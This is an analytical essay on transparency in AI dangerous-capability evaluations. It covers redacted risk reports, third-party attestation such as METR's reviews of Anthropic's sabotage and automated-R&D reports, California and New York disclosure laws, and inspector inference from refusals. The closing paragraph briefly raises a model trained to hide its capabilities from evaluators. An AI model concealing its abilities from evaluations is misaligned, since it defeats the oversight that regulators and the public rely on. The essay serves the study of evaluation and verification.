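The missing example questions are hard to excuse, because even the cautious Frontier Model Forum, to which all three companies belong, had recommended publishing one for each benchmark with the hazardous parts redacted. Without an example, readers could not tell whether Anthropic's private set of 33 questions about biological weapons tested a model's ability to recall facts or to work out a plan.

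The danger of publishing explains the missing elicitation details better than it explains the developers' other omissions. But the developers could still have reported more about their general approach and shown the rest to an outsider.

The risk of misuse is a poor excuse for not stating which results would have changed a conclusion. A sentence such as "a score above 60 per cent would have led us to raise the risk level" contains nothing an attacker could use. A more innocent explanation for the omission is that developers often weigh several kinds of evidence together and may not have decided in advance how to combine them. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how the results together would indicate a higher or lower risk. Mowshowitz's complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 shows that the problem persisted in November 2026.

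Omissions like these can change what readers conclude. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

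In the o3 report, OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score of 59 per cent on the virology test. It used a version in which the model picks one right answer. On a harder version run by the test's creators, in which the model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI stated which version it used but did not warn that this version might be too easy to separate the two models. The creators recommended the harder version only after the report came out, so OpenAI was probably not trying to hide the improvement.

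Comparing developers also helps test a secrecy claim. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for its virology results, and the other two companies published human baselines. If one developer publishes a type of detail without apparent harm, another needs a specific reason for calling it dangerous. A similar comparison would work between states, especially if one had already published the same kind of information about an earlier model.

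Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them, and they accept that others might grade some items differently. They examined only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open. Their general impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time, so the counts should not be taken to describe reports in 2026.

### Other reasons for leaving things out

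Developers have several reasons for withholding details that have nothing to do with attackers.

One reason for secrecy is to keep test questions out of later models' training data. This is a good reason to keep a whole question set private, but a weak reason to withhold one example, and no reason to withhold the number of questions or the scoring method.

Elicitation methods can be trade secrets, because the techniques that bring out a model's ability in biology may also improve it for paying customers. But a company that withholds its methods for this reason can openly say so.

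Haste probably explains many omissions too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes developers writing reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with several internal teams and outside testers involved. Under those conditions, someone can easily forget to copy a baseline from a published paper. A developer that left something out in haste should be able to supply it when asked, and the schedule stops being an excuse after a few weeks.

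Developers can also have an interest in making a model look safer than it is. Ho and Berg note that a worrying result can bring extra safety requirements, which gives a company a reason to test or report too little. Carelessness should leave gaps in reassuring and worrying results alike. If the gaps are mostly in the most worrying results, and the developer still won't fill them when asked, a pretext becomes more likely. But this pattern is not conclusive, because worrying results are also the most dangerous to describe in detail.

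A developer's secrecy claims are more credible if it is also willing to publish embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could have tried to withhold this on security grounds. Publishing it is evidence that the company does not habitually use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, though it could still be hiding something worse.

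### Redaction, attestation and delay

If part of a document really is dangerous, its owner can protect that part and still give readers some way to check the claim.

The simplest way to keep dangerous details secret is to redact only the words that reveal them. The test's owner marks each cut in the text, states how much is missing and gives the reason. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an imaginary test question and answer redacted in this way. The names and steps are removed, but a reader can still see that the answer had four steps, about 600 words in total, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty for the test.

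The stated reason for secrecy should be specific enough to dispute, and "security" is too vague. The standard gives three examples of potentially dangerous information: detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on carrying out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens, if it is not widely known. An owner could state which of these applies to each redaction without revealing what was removed. An inspector would then notice if the owner had put a sample size or a confidence interval in one of these categories.

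Readers still have to take the owner's word for what is under the redaction. Attestation lets an independent party read the full text and report publicly on what it found. Under the standard, developers lose no credit for omitting sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a relevant statement from that body.

The attester should answer the question the redaction left open. If the developer has withheld its elicitation methods, for instance, the attester should say whether they were good enough for a low score to be reassuring. A statement that the attester "reviewed the material" would be of very little use.

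Before the test, a developer could also tell the attester privately that a score below 60 per cent would count as strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the developer later changed the threshold to suit the result, the attester would know. This works even when the developer has a good reason not to publish the threshold.

Delaying publication makes sense for information that will become less dangerous, such as a way around a safeguard that the developer is about to repair. The owner of the information should describe what it is withholding by category, name the event that will end the danger, and set a date to review the decision if that event has not happened. It should also give an attester a copy at the start, so that it cannot quietly change the document before releasing it. Someone using delay as a pretext would prefer to leave it open-ended.

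### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some of the best evidence on how attestation works comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and had access to unpublished material. The reviews cover the risk that a model might sabotage people's work or automate research, so they are evidence about attestation but not about weapons tests.

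Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions of its sabotage risk report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. These covered matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters training data, and the stated reasons were misuse and commercial sensitivity. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. It judged the redactions justified on balance.

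Part of the argument depended on redacted information about how much more capable some models were than others, so METR also recommended adding a summary of it. In response, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Claude Opus 4 and that METR had used it, but kept the estimate itself secret.

Five months later, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. But none of the five redactions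 significantly reduced the public's understanding of the risk.

These small corrections make the attestation more believable than unqualified approval would have been. They also show that a company doesn't have to present every secret as a public danger. Most of these cuts protected Anthropic's business, and Anthropic labelled them that way.

A review of redactions has a large gap, however, because it covers only what the writer put into the document and then removed. Anthropic told METR privately, but did not say in its report, that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. METR mentioned this in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each thing it had disclosed only in private.

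The gap was wider in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, but Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

Anthropic had argued that the risk from a model automating research was very low, mainly on the basis of a survey of 16 employees. METR called the published evidence inadequate. On the most important question, the lowest probability the employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent", so their answers could not show that the chance was tiny. METR also learned that one of the 16 had never directly answered that question. It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

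This kind of finding is more useful to an inspector than approval of the redactions. Anthropic's answers could all have been reported accurately and still been too weak to support its claim.

METR had less independence than an inspector would need, because Anthropic could veto publication of the May review. Anthropic did not use that power, and METR was free throughout to disclose that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR says it wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons and says it lacks expertise in those fields, so a weapons-uplift file would need a different attester or additional specialists.

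Such reviews are not yet routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but had not. METR, however, has extended its approach to several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. This statement leaves readers with much less to guess about the redactions, without revealing any secrets.

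### What the law requires

California law requires some of these practices. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with a very large amount of computing power. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

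The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Because trade secrets are a separate ground for redaction, a company has less need to disguise a commercial reason as a safety reason.

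The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An invented safety reason might break this rule, and investigators could compare the stated reason with the stored original to help prove it.

The law's main weakness is that it requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out a detail without redacting it or having to explain why. The law also doesn't require an independent party to check the redactions.

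The law does include a version of the substitution principle in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risk from information a model produces if people could already find it in much the same form elsewhere. The redaction rule has no such test. A developer might therefore argue that its model's answers add no danger because the information is already public, then redact similar information from its report on public safety grounds. The developer would have to show that the redaction was necessary, but the law does not explain how to judge that.

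New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March bring it into line with California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that some provisions still differ markedly, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. Those rules could perhaps define what counts as an adequate justification.

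The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on confidential reporting. Companies that sign it send their model reports to the EU's AI Office and can limit what they publish to a summary with sensitive material removed. The regulator can see more than the public, which is closer to what a ban between states would need.

These rules would make some excuses harder to believe. If a company has to keep an unredacted file for five years, its government cannot easily claim that the file no longer exists. But none of the rules gives a foreign government a right to see anything.

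### What an inspector can infer from a refusal

The narrower a request is, the fewer good reasons there are to refuse it. A refusal is then stronger evidence that something is wrong.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is violating a ban on AI help with weapons. Among 100 such states, 20 would be violators and 80 would be honest. The inspector asks each state for its whole test file. Half of the honest states refuse because the file contains things that deserve protection, and 90 per cent of the violators also refuse. Of the 58 states that refuse, 40 are honest and 18, or 31 per cent, are violators. A refusal therefore raises the inspector's suspicion only from 20 to 31 per cent.

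Now suppose the inspector asks only for a score and an attester's statement that it is accurate. Hardly any honest state has a reason to object, so only 5 per cent refuse. A true score might expose a violator, so 70 per cent of violators refuse. With 4 honest states and 14 violators refusing, a refusal raises the inspector's estimate of the probability that the state is a violator to 78 per cent.

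| Request | Honest states that refuse | Violators that refuse | Chance of violation after a refusal | Chance of violation after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test file | 50% | 90% | 31% | 5% |
| Attested score only | 5% | 70% | 78% | 7% |

The violators are less likely to refuse the narrow request than a request for the whole file, but the honest states' refusal rate falls much further, from 50 to 5 per cent, so a refusal is more informative. Compliance is slightly less reassuring, because a violator finds it easier to hand over a score than a whole file.

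An inspector can ask for the whole file first and then for the attested score. If a state refuses the file but provides the score, the chance that it is a violator falls to about 12 per cent, which is lower than before the inspector asked for anything. If it refuses both, the chance rises to 86 per cent. These figures assume that, among violators and compliant states alike, those that refuse the file are no more likely to refuse the score. In practice they might be, for example because a government dislikes foreign inspectors in general, and a second refusal would then raise the chance by less.

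The most important number is the share of honest states that would refuse. If it were 25 per cent for the narrow request instead of 5, a refusal would raise suspicion only to 41 per cent. American officials made roughly the mistake of setting this share too low when they underestimated how many reasons Iraq had to refuse. A government can estimate the share by asking whether it would accept the same request about its own models. If its own security officials object, it should not treat the other side's objection as proof of guilt.

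Narrow requests also make pretexts easier to expose through bargaining. A state worried about leaks could let the attester read the file on a computer that never leaves the building, and one worried about revealing its methods could share only the score. If the state keeps raising new objections after the inspector has met each earlier one, its original reason was probably a pretext.

### Finding an attester and judging the test

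All this depends on an attester whom both sides trust, and there may not be one. China might not accept the UK AI Security Institute's word about an American model, and the United States might not accept a Chinese institute's word about a Chinese one. Kimmel describes low trust on both sides: Washington is unsure of China's aims, and Chinese state media complain that the United States mixes up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

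Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institutional structure that combines the ability to evaluate models, national security authority and diplomatic coordination. A technical institute might understand the file but lack permission to discuss it with foreigners, while a security agency might have permission but lack the expertise.

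The two states could each name an attester and require both to sign the statement. Each side would then have an attester it trusted, but it would also have to give access to one chosen by its rival, which brings back part of the risk that attestation was supposed to remove. The states could limit that risk by agreeing in advance on the questions and the form of the answers. For example, the attesters might be allowed to report only the score, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the elicitation was adequate. If the attesters disagreed, they could say so without explaining why.

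A violator can also comply with a narrow request by testing its model weakly and reporting the low score honestly. In the example, 70 per cent of violators refused to provide an attested score. If they learned to test weakly instead, perhaps only 10 per cent would refuse. The request would then be almost useless, because a refusal would raise suspicion from 20 per cent to just 33 per cent, and compliance would lower it only to 19 per cent.

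The inspector should therefore ask the attester to judge the test as well as the score. Reed and colleagues similarly recommend that a third party check whether companies' elicitation followed best practice. Suppose the attester detects two thirds of the weak tests and never faults an honest state's test. It then catches 12 of the 18 violators that comply, and the other 6 pass along with 76 honest states. A state that passes has about a 7 per cent chance of being a violator, the same as when violators mostly refused. The attester would need to know a great deal about eliciting that kind of model, and could still fail to notice that a developer had trained its model to hide what it can do.
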